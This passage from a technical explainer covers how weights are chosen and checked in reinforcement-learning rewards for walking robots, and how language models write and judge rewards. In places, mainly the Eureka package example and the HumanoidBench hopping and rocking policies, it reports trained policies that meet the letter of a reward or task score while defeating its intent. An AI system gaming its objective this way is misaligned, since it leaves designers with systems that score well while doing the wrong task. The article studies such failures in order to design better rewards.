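Applying the method to a walking robot would be much harder. It requires predicting what the robot would do under many alternative rewards, which for a learned gait means many training runs. It also assumes that designers' errors are random, but the Hungry-Thirsty participants tended to make the same kind of error. A robot that plans for the worst will avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Finally, the true reward may not be any weighted sum of the available terms. Knox and colleagues describe a taxi that always stops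 halfway and another that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. A term for distance covered gives both the same average, but most passengers would prefer the second.

### Which trades the reward accepts

An engineer can learn a lot about a tuned reward by working out how much of one thing the robot can give up for more of another without lowering the return. This requires no further training. The engineer can then ask whether they would accept the same trade.

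Knox and colleagues did this with published driving rewards. Seven of the nine they could evaluate already failed the simplest comparison, as described earlier, because a drive that ended in a crash earned more than staying parked. A second test applied to all nine. It compared staying parked with a gamble in which the car completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The two are equally good when

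G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p, the probability of success, gives the crash rate at which driving is no better than staying parked. Suppose a reward gives 1 per kilometre and −20 for a crash, and the trip is ten kilometres long. Success is worth 10, a crash halfway is worth 5 − 20 = −15, and staying parked is worth 0. Driving breaks even at p = 0.6, or one crash for every 20 kilometres driven. A designer who wanted at least 100,000 kilometres between crashes would need a penalty of 100,000, although 20 may already look severe next to a reward of 1.

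All nine rewards set a lower safety standard than the driving of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, as estimated by Knox and colleagues. Even the strictest allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as such a driver. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but the gap is too large for either point to matter much.

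Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low. If it starts high, a car that still drives badly may learn never to move, just as a quadruped may learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, so that the final reward expresses what the designer wants.

The same test works on the Lite3 reward. Perfect tracking of the linear velocity adds 1.0 per step, and contact by a body part that shouldn't touch anything subtracts 1.0 per step. The published table doesn't specify whether the shins are among those parts, but suppose they are. At fifty steps per second, a shin that touches something for one step every second reduces the reward by an average of 0.02 per step, which a 2% gain in tracking reward would offset.

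A very small improvement in speed tracking offsets the penalty for the knocks. With σ at 0.25, a robot that is always 0.07 m/s off its commanded speed earns a tracking reward of 0.98, so eliminating that error is enough. If the error is larger to begin with, an even smaller improvement is enough because the tracking curve is steeper there. For example, the robot could reduce its error from 0.35 m/s to 0.338 m/s.

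The table shows what else the same 0.02 per step would pay for, if nothing else about the movement changed.

| Reward term | Weight | What a 2% gain in tracking pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | −1.0 | one unwanted contact in every 50 steps |
| Base height | −1.0 | a trunk 14 cm below its 36 cm target |
| Base orientation | −0.2 | a constant tilt of 18° |
| Vertical velocity | −2.0 | a trunk that moves up or down at 0.1 m/s |
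| Foot slip | −0.05 | feet that slide at a combined 0.4 m/s |
| Joint position limit | −10.0 | joints a combined 0.1° past their limits |

Hardly any engineer would lower the trunk by more than a third to follow a command 2% better. Even if the reward weights permit that trade, the robot can still walk at the right height, because a deep crouch strains the motors and hinders a fast gait. These physical limits can keep the trunk up even when the height weight is wrong.

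The collision weight also makes sense as the product of a tuning loop. A robot crawling on two shins would lose 2.0 per step, which exceeds the most the two tracking terms can add together, so a weight of −1 is large enough to rule out crawling, a fault an engineer would notice at once. The engineer may never have had to decide how heavily to penalize an occasional knock.

A bad trade in the table means that the reward ranks two behaviors differently than the designer does. The trained policy may not make that trade, since the robot's body may not allow it or the learner may not have found it. Knox and colleagues likewise note that one such mismatch shows a flaw without showing how serious it is, unless the designer feels strongly about the pair.

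A designer could make weights meaningful from the start by measuring every term in the same unit. For self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues propose using money, since governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. A robot's owner could estimate the repair bill for a thousand shin knocks and the dollar value of faster walking, but would find it harder to price noise or an awkward gait.

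### High scores for hopping and rocking

The trades above come from arithmetic, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran a physical version of the test on HumanoidBench, whose reward for walking combines scores for posture, forward speed and low effort. Of 67 rated clips of trained humanoids that were supposed to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the human raters found all nine unnatural.

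These policies were trained on rewards written by language models, so their strange movements could have come from those rewards or from the learner. The paper ruled these out as the whole explanation by testing two controllers written by hand. One hopped while facing backward and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much of the benchmark's reward as the nine trained policies. Neither controller was trained, so their high scores must come from the benchmark's reward itself.

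The scripted controllers show that a high score isn't evidence of a proper walk, although a proper walk might score higher than hopping. The test doesn't establish how the benchmark's designers arrived at their reward, so it illustrates a flaw that tuning can leave behind but doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Why the reward may not need to be right

An engineer can reasonably answer that only the policy goes on the robot. The reward stays on the training computer, along with the learning rate and the number of simulated robots, and nobody expects a learning rate to express what the designer wants. If a foot air time weight of 1.0 leads to a safe gait and the team has tested that gait thoroughly, it doesn't matter what the weight would imply about some other gait.

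This is a good argument, and Singh and colleagues' result supports it, since the best reward for their creature was a poor description of the goal. Knox and colleagues also accept tuning by trial and error when the designer keeps the true reward separate and tunes only the additional terms meant to help the learner, or when a rollout changes the designer's idea of good performance and the reward is changed to match.

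Careful teams also test how their policies behave. Yang and colleagues judged theirs by success rates, tracking errors and trials on a real Lite3 robot, which walked on sand, grass and stepping stones after training only on flat ground. These tests measure the policies directly, so the results would be equally good evidence even if the reward made no sense.

But the argument applies only to the policy that the team tested. Training again with the same weights produces a new policy, which the old tests don't cover. Knox and colleagues suspect that this happens routinely at the end of a project, because designers probably train the final policy for longer than the ones they used for tuning. The team can inspect the new policy too, but then the weights have only shortened the search, and the team still has to do all the checking.

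A trained policy doesn't use the reward, so whether it can handle new terrain such as stairs depends on what it has already learned. But if the team trains on stairs, all the weights that had no effect on flat ground start to affect what the policy learns. Ratner and colleagues make the same point about robot planning, where several rewards may produce the right behavior in every training environment but only some will work in new ones.

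A stronger learner can find a bad trade-off that the weights allow but a weaker learner missed. Suppose the Lite3 could turn more sharply by briefly bracing a shin against the ground. A learner that never discovers this move produces a clean gait, and the engineer concludes that −1 is a suitable collision weight. A better learner finds the move and keeps it if the added tracking reward exceeds the collision penalty. The second policy then earns a higher return under the same weights.

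Better learners can also make the weights less important. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a modest learner for some of its tasks because a stronger one solves several of them under almost any reasonable reward. This helps an engineer who only needs the arm to open a drawer, but it also makes success with a strong learner weaker evidence that the weights were well chosen.

The argument is weakest when people use the reward as a score, because that treats it as a statement of what is good. Yang and colleagues reported average reward per step for their four kinds of policy, alongside other measures. The table shows the two best kinds and the plain policy.

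| Policy | Reward per step | Velocity error | Success at three times the trunk mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMA (estimates conditions from recent history) | 0.0145 | 0.097 m/s | 36.4% |
| CARO (senses unexpected loads on the joints) | 0.0143 | 0.105 m/s | 64.5% |
| Plain policy | 0.0128 | 0.138 m/s | 0% |

RMA earns the highest reward by a little over 1%, but CARO does much better with the heaviest load, where RMA fails almost twice as often. Yang and colleagues openly present this as a trade-off between tracking and robustness, and their reward and error columns average over all the loads and terrains they tested. But a reader who had only the reward column would choose RMA without knowing how often it fails with the heaviest load.

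Knox and colleagues warn that a tuned reward also makes comparisons between learners unfair, because the designer has adjusted it to suit the learner used during tuning.

### What selection by eye leaves out

Watching rollouts teaches engineers something about what they want. Many people wouldn't think to forbid stamping until they saw a robot stamp. But engineers can learn this way only from faults that the robot produces in training and that are visible on video. People also judge some kinds of video poorly, as the ratings of assistive arms showed.

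Some requirements can't be checked by watching a simulated video. The video usually has no sound, so a loud gait can look fine. The guide-dog team mentioned earlier needed a penalty on foot forces to make the steps quieter. Hot motors and worn gears don't show up either. Knox and colleagues describe a car that brakes safely but so late that it frightens the passenger. A quadruped that stops just short of someone's legs could have the same effect while following its velocity command perfectly.

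If no reward term measures a quantity, the reward treats all values of that quantity as equally good, whether or not the designer meant that. Tuning the existing weights can only make the unwanted behavior less likely indirectly, by changing something related to it, and that relation may not hold on another floor or with another load.

Selection by eye also misses rare faults. If an engineer watches twenty ten-second clips, a fault that happens about once an hour has only about a 5% chance of appearing. A single twenty-second episode across 4,096 simulated robots covers almost 23 hours of walking and would contain about 23 such faults, but the engineer can find them in the log only if someone has already thought to count them.

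## Methods that take over part of the tuning

An engineer normally has to train a policy to find out whether new weights are better than the old ones. A quicker check uses existing rollouts. Someone decides which rollout in each pair is better, and a program checks whether the new weights give that rollout the higher return. This takes no training because the program only multiplies logged values by the weights and adds them up.

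### Comparing the reward with an expert's ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient turns this check into one number. Muslimani and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and define it as

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means that the reward reverses every preference. If there are no ties and the reward agrees with the expert on 12 of 15 pairs, the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

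The expert can also rank gambles. In an example from the same paper, a self-driving car's return is 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the other averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it scores higher than a parked car. An expert who would rather leave such a car parked disagrees with the reward about this pair but agrees about the other five pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so a fairly high value can hide a serious error.

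In the first study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners chose between two finished rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld. Seeing the coefficient raised their success rate by 41%, from the 65% reported earlier to about 92%. Choosing between two rewards is much easier than setting weights, so the researchers followed up in 2026 with the Lunar Lander study, in which 11 practitioners tuned eight weights. One of the researchers played the expert and picked the better clip in each of 148 pairs, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. After every change, all participants saw each clip's return under their current weights, so they could count for themselves how often the returns agreed with the expert's picks. Six of them also saw the coefficient.

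| | With the coefficient | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Landings on the pad with the final reward | 63% | 20% |
| Average number of weight adjustments | 44 | 50 |

The group with the coefficient also rated its workload about 30% lower. The difference in landings just passes the paper's one-sided significance test (p = 0.042), but the groups are very small. The published standard error of 0.20 is the largest possible for five people with an average of 0.20, so one participant's reward led to a landing on the pad nearly every time and the other four rewards almost never did. If one of those four had also succeeded, the average would have been about 0.40.

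The coefficient barely reduced the number of adjustments, so the researchers also had a program adjust the weights. They replaced the count of agreements with a smooth function of the difference in returns, so that the program could improve the weights in small steps. With weights learned this way from the 148 preferences, the lander landed on the pad in 70% of runs, about as often as with the weights participants chose using the coefficient. It did so in 100% of runs with the reward that comes with Lunar Lander.

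Someone still has to choose the reward terms, the expert and the clips. If every clip shows a robot on a flat floor, the coefficient can't test a term for hitting stairs. The clips also have to differ enough to be worth ranking. Muslimani and colleagues got theirs by training agents on several different rewards, which a tuning campaign does anyway. A reward can also rank every clip correctly and still be hard to learn from, like the tracking term that gives almost no reward to a robot moving slowly when the commanded speed is 5 m/s.

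### Tuning for one environment at a time

Weights that work on a slope may fail on stairs, and correcting them for stairs may spoil the gait on the slope. Ratner and colleagues proposed in 2018 that designers tune a separate set of weights for each environment and leave the compromise to an algorithm. The algorithm uses the same model of the designer as inverse reward design:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

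Here w̃ᵢ is the set of weights the designer chose in environment Mᵢ, and w is a candidate for the true weights. A candidate is plausible if the behavior the designer settled on in each environment scores well under it. In a new environment, the robot plans with the average of the plausible weights.

Thirty people tried both ways of tuning on five grid maps, and sixty tried both with the simulated arm. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less true reward the robot's plan earns than the best plan, in environments the participants had not seen. Tuning separately reduced regret by an average of 69.8%, and participants found it much easier. The algorithm itself could have caused some of the improvement, so the researchers also applied it to the weights people had tuned for all environments together. Separate tuning still led to lower regret.

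Separate tuning helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. The two approaches did about equally well when every map contained all five types or only two. Separate tuning saved a significant amount of time with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

A walking robot seems to be one of the less favorable cases, because torque, trunk tilt and action rate matter on every kind of ground. With a learned gait, the weights would also have to be tuned separately for each environment, and the algorithm would need many more training runs, as in inverse reward design.

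### Limits in place of weights

Many penalties exist only to keep a quantity within bounds. An engineer who penalizes fast leg swings may not care whether a joint turns at 0.5 or 1 radian per second, as long as it never turns fast enough to cause damage. Ishihara and colleagues therefore replaced the entire reward with limits in physical units. Their six-legged robot had to stand up without its body touching the floor or any hip joint exceeding 2.0 radians per second. At the end, each hip had to be within 0.001 radians of its target angle and each telescopic knee within a millimetre of its target position.

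A function gₘ measures how far the robot is within limit m, and its discounted total must be at least zero on average. Training then solves

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: Σₘ λₘ E[Σₜ γᵗ gₘ(sₜ, aₜ)]

The numbers λₘ, called Lagrange multipliers, do the job of the weights. The learner improves the policy π for the current multipliers, and at regular intervals the program also adjusts the multipliers. In simplified form, the adjustment is

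λₘ ← max(0, λₘ − α × Gₘ)

where Gₘ is the average discounted total of gₘ and α sets the size of the change. If the robot breaks a limit, Gₘ is negative and the multiplier grows. If the robot stays well within the limit, the multiplier shrinks.

In Ishihara and colleagues' experiment, the multiplier for falling settled early because the robot soon learned not to fall, while the multipliers for pose, body contact and leg speed kept growing. These changes happened within one training run, whereas an engineer might make similar changes over a dozen. The multipliers can also compensate for a change of unit. If the code measures a distance in centimetres instead of metres, gₘ becomes 100 times as large, and the multiplier can settle at a hundredth of its old value.

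With the trained policy, the real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses. In simulation, the joints stayed below the speed limit on average, but the body occasionally touched the floor, although the limit allowed no contact. The limits also conflicted with each other. The final pose scored 0.925 out of 1 with only the pose and fall limits, and 0.896 with all the limits.

The comparison with hand-designed rewards is less convincing. Each of the five rewards that failed combined a single pose term with a fixed penalty of −1 for falling, and the paper doesn't report a search over their weights. The choice of learner also mattered, since a version of the method based on PPO, the usual algorithm for walking robots, failed to learn the task.

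The engineer still has to choose the limits, but a limit of 2.0 radians per second is easier to justify than a weight of −0.05, because it can come from the robot's specifications. A single policy must also be able to satisfy all the limits, or some multipliers will keep growing. Some goals have no natural limit. For walking as fast as possible, Ishihara and colleagues suggest combining limits with an ordinary reward.

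### Weights that change as the robot tilts

Multipliers that start near zero take time to grow, and a robot can break its limits in the meantime. That is acceptable in a simulator but not for a heavy robot that learns on real ground. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, instead calculate the weights directly from how close the robot is to its limits. Their method, ROGER, divides each penalty by its threshold to get a ratio xᵢ, and then sets

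Δ = min(1, Σᵢ xᵢ²)

weight of the main reward = 1 − Δ

weight of penalty i = Δ × xᵢ² / Σⱼ xⱼ²

The table shows the resulting weights for a robot that tilts only sideways and has a threshold of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

| Sideways tilt | Weight of forward speed | Weight of tilt penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 rad | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 rad | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 rad | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 rad | 0 | 1 |

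At the threshold, forward speed no longer adds to the reward, so the learner can increase it only by reducing the tilt. In practice, the weights shift earlier than in the table because the method allows a margin of three standard deviations for randomness in the robot's movements.

In a simulation of a 60-kilogram quadruped, the robot trained with ROGER exceeded a threshold once in 50,000 steps and reached 0.6 m/s, as fast as a robot trained on speed alone. With a fixed penalty chosen by grid search, it reached about 0.3 m/s. The paper reports a 50% improvement, but 0.6 m/s is about twice that speed. The researchers then trained the physical robot from scratch five times, for about an hour each time, and it never fell. On a simulated one-legged hopper, which loses its balance more easily, ROGER reduced torque by 57% compared with the standard weights but could not rule out falls.

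The quadruped's reward had only three terms: forward speed, sideways tilt and forward tilt. If the main reward combines several terms, someone has to set their relative weights by hand. The physical robot also learned short steps with little foot lift, which kept it stable while it explored. When it later had to cross raised steps, its first attempts failed, and the researchers restarted training from a trot in place that lifted the feet higher. ROGER balances only the terms it is given and can't add missing ones, such as a term for foot height.

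### Terms that leave the best policy unchanged

Some style terms are there mainly to guide the learner. An engineer can write such a term so that, in theory, its weight has no effect on which policy is best. Suppose Φ(s) is high when the trunk is at a good height. The usual style term adds Φ at every step. A potential-based term instead adds the change

γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

so the robot earns reward for moving towards the right height and loses it for moving away. Over a long run, the intermediate values cancel:

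Σₜ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the starting state s₀, so every policy that starts there gets the same amount, whatever the weight.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested this on a simulated humanoid that learned to run. They first tuned a basic reward by hand, then added terms for an upright trunk, trunk height and joint positions, in either the usual or the potential-based form. The potential-based terms made learning only marginally faster, but results were much less sensitive to their weights when each was varied from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With the usual form, high weights made the robot neglect its main task, especially when the term rewarded an upright trunk, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

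A short calculation suggests one reason. Including the discount factor in the new terms made training unstable, so Jeon and colleagues set it to 1 there while keeping 0.99 for the return. The values then no longer cancel completely, and the total becomes

−Φ(s₀) + 0.01 × Σₜ₌₁ 0.99ᵗ⁻¹ Φ(sₜ)

The second part is the usual style term with about a hundredth of the weight. The tuned potential-based weights were all 1. Even with its weight raised to 10, a potential-based term affected which policy was best only about as much as a usual term with a weight of 0.1, whereas the tuned weights in the usual form were between 1 and 5. Much of the robustness may therefore come from how weakly the potential-based terms influence the final gait.

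A weak influence is a disadvantage if the term describes something the engineer actually wants. The target trunk height was 0.60 metres, and the robot ran at 0.596 metres with the usual terms and 0.639 metres with the potential-based terms. Before choosing a form, the engineer has to decide whether a term is part of the goal or only helps the learner. Knox and colleagues found that the driving papers they examined did not make this distinction.

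### A language model writes the reward

In the methods so far, a person still chooses the reward terms. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates that choice too, using a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* illustrates one round with a robot arm learning to press a button. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes eight different reward programs. Eureka trains a policy on each. In this example, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. Eureka keeps the reward with the best task score and gives the model a record of how each of that reward's terms changed during training. The model then uses this record to write the next eight versions.

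Eureka does not inspect rollouts, so a person has to supply a task score that captures everything important. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues show what can go wrong when the score leaves something important out.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a task in which a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. The policy trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead, which counted as a success.

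The Reward Design Agent uses a model that can interpret images. The model splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several rewards, each a weighted sum with one component per subtask. After a policy is trained on each reward, the model scores every subtask in the policy's rollouts from 0 to 1 and gives a reason. The system keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average score, and the model revises both the subtasks and the reward.

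In one round of the package task, the robot pushed the box with its torso. The model scored hand contact at 0.5 and generated a note that the robot was leaning on the box. It then multiplied the reward for moving the box by a contact measure that is zero unless both hands touch the box. Changing the weights could not have had quite the same effect, because in a weighted sum faster pushing can always make up for poor hand contact.

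Lee and colleagues compared the two systems on 12 tabletop robot-arm tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | System | Match with the instruction | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| ManiSkill | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| HumanoidBench | Reward Design Agent | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| HumanoidBench | Eureka | 0.47 | 0.52 |

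Looking at rollouts seems to account for most of the improvement. On two of the tasks, adding this step to a version of Eureka raised the score for matching the instruction from 0.35 to 0.82. But another model, GPT-4.1, assigned the scores from videos, and the paper doesn't report ratings by people. If both models miss the same faults, the scores will be too high.

Other projects divide the work differently. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), language models propose the form of the requirements for a simulated quadruped, and the numbers come from recorded expert movements. In *MAPL* (2026), a language model compares pairs of rollouts on several objectives, and the system learns a reward from those comparisons. The paper's reason for not asking the model for weights directly is that language models have a limited grasp of numerical reward values,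 so the rewards they write still need substantial manual tuning on complex tasks.

### How much the automatic loop adds

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested whether the refinements each of these systems adds are helpful. It compared six published systems, using the same learner on each benchmark and, for all but one system, 40 trained policies per search. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards instead of a single winner, did best overall, but most of the others performed about equally well.

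The researchers then switched 30 design choices on and off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last one
- giving the model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its work

With 30 separate tests at the usual 95% level, about one useless choice would look helpful by chance, so even this short list may be slightly too long.

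Gains also shrank from round to round, which the paper attributes to the later rounds mainly adjusting coefficients. In a separate test, Eureka was limited to 16 rewards per task. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, writing all 16 at once and keeping the best worked about as well as revising them over several rounds based on the results. Revision helped on the other three tasks, which were harder to solve.

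None of the tasks involved a quadruped following velocity commands with a long list of penalties. A search on such a task would also be slow, since training 40 policies at four hours each would take one graphics card almost a week.

### What a model can miss on video

Like a person, a model that judges rollouts from images has difficulty with anything the images don't show, such as contact force. When the researchers compared the ratings of their model, Claude Opus 5, with the benchmark scores on clips that people had also rated, the model was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies. On good ones, its ratings were off by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. A system that relies on such a judge therefore gets less reliable guidance as its policies improve, which is when a human tuner would be working on the fine details of the gait.

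The judge also received only twenty frames from each rollout. For an episode of 1,000 steps, that is one frame every 50 steps, or one per second for a quadruped controlled 50 times a second. The legs in the earlier air-time example complete a stride every 0.4 seconds. From these frames, a judge could detect a crouch or a leaning trunk, but it would probably miss trembling joints, a slight limp or a foot that drags for part of each step.

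More frames would help with some of these faults, and logged numbers with others. The paper recommends giving the judge any measurement the task depends on, such as velocity when the task is about speed. Someone has to know which measurements those are and check that the clips show what the judge is rating. In this study, the model had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result, and people found the problem only when they looked at the clips themselves.
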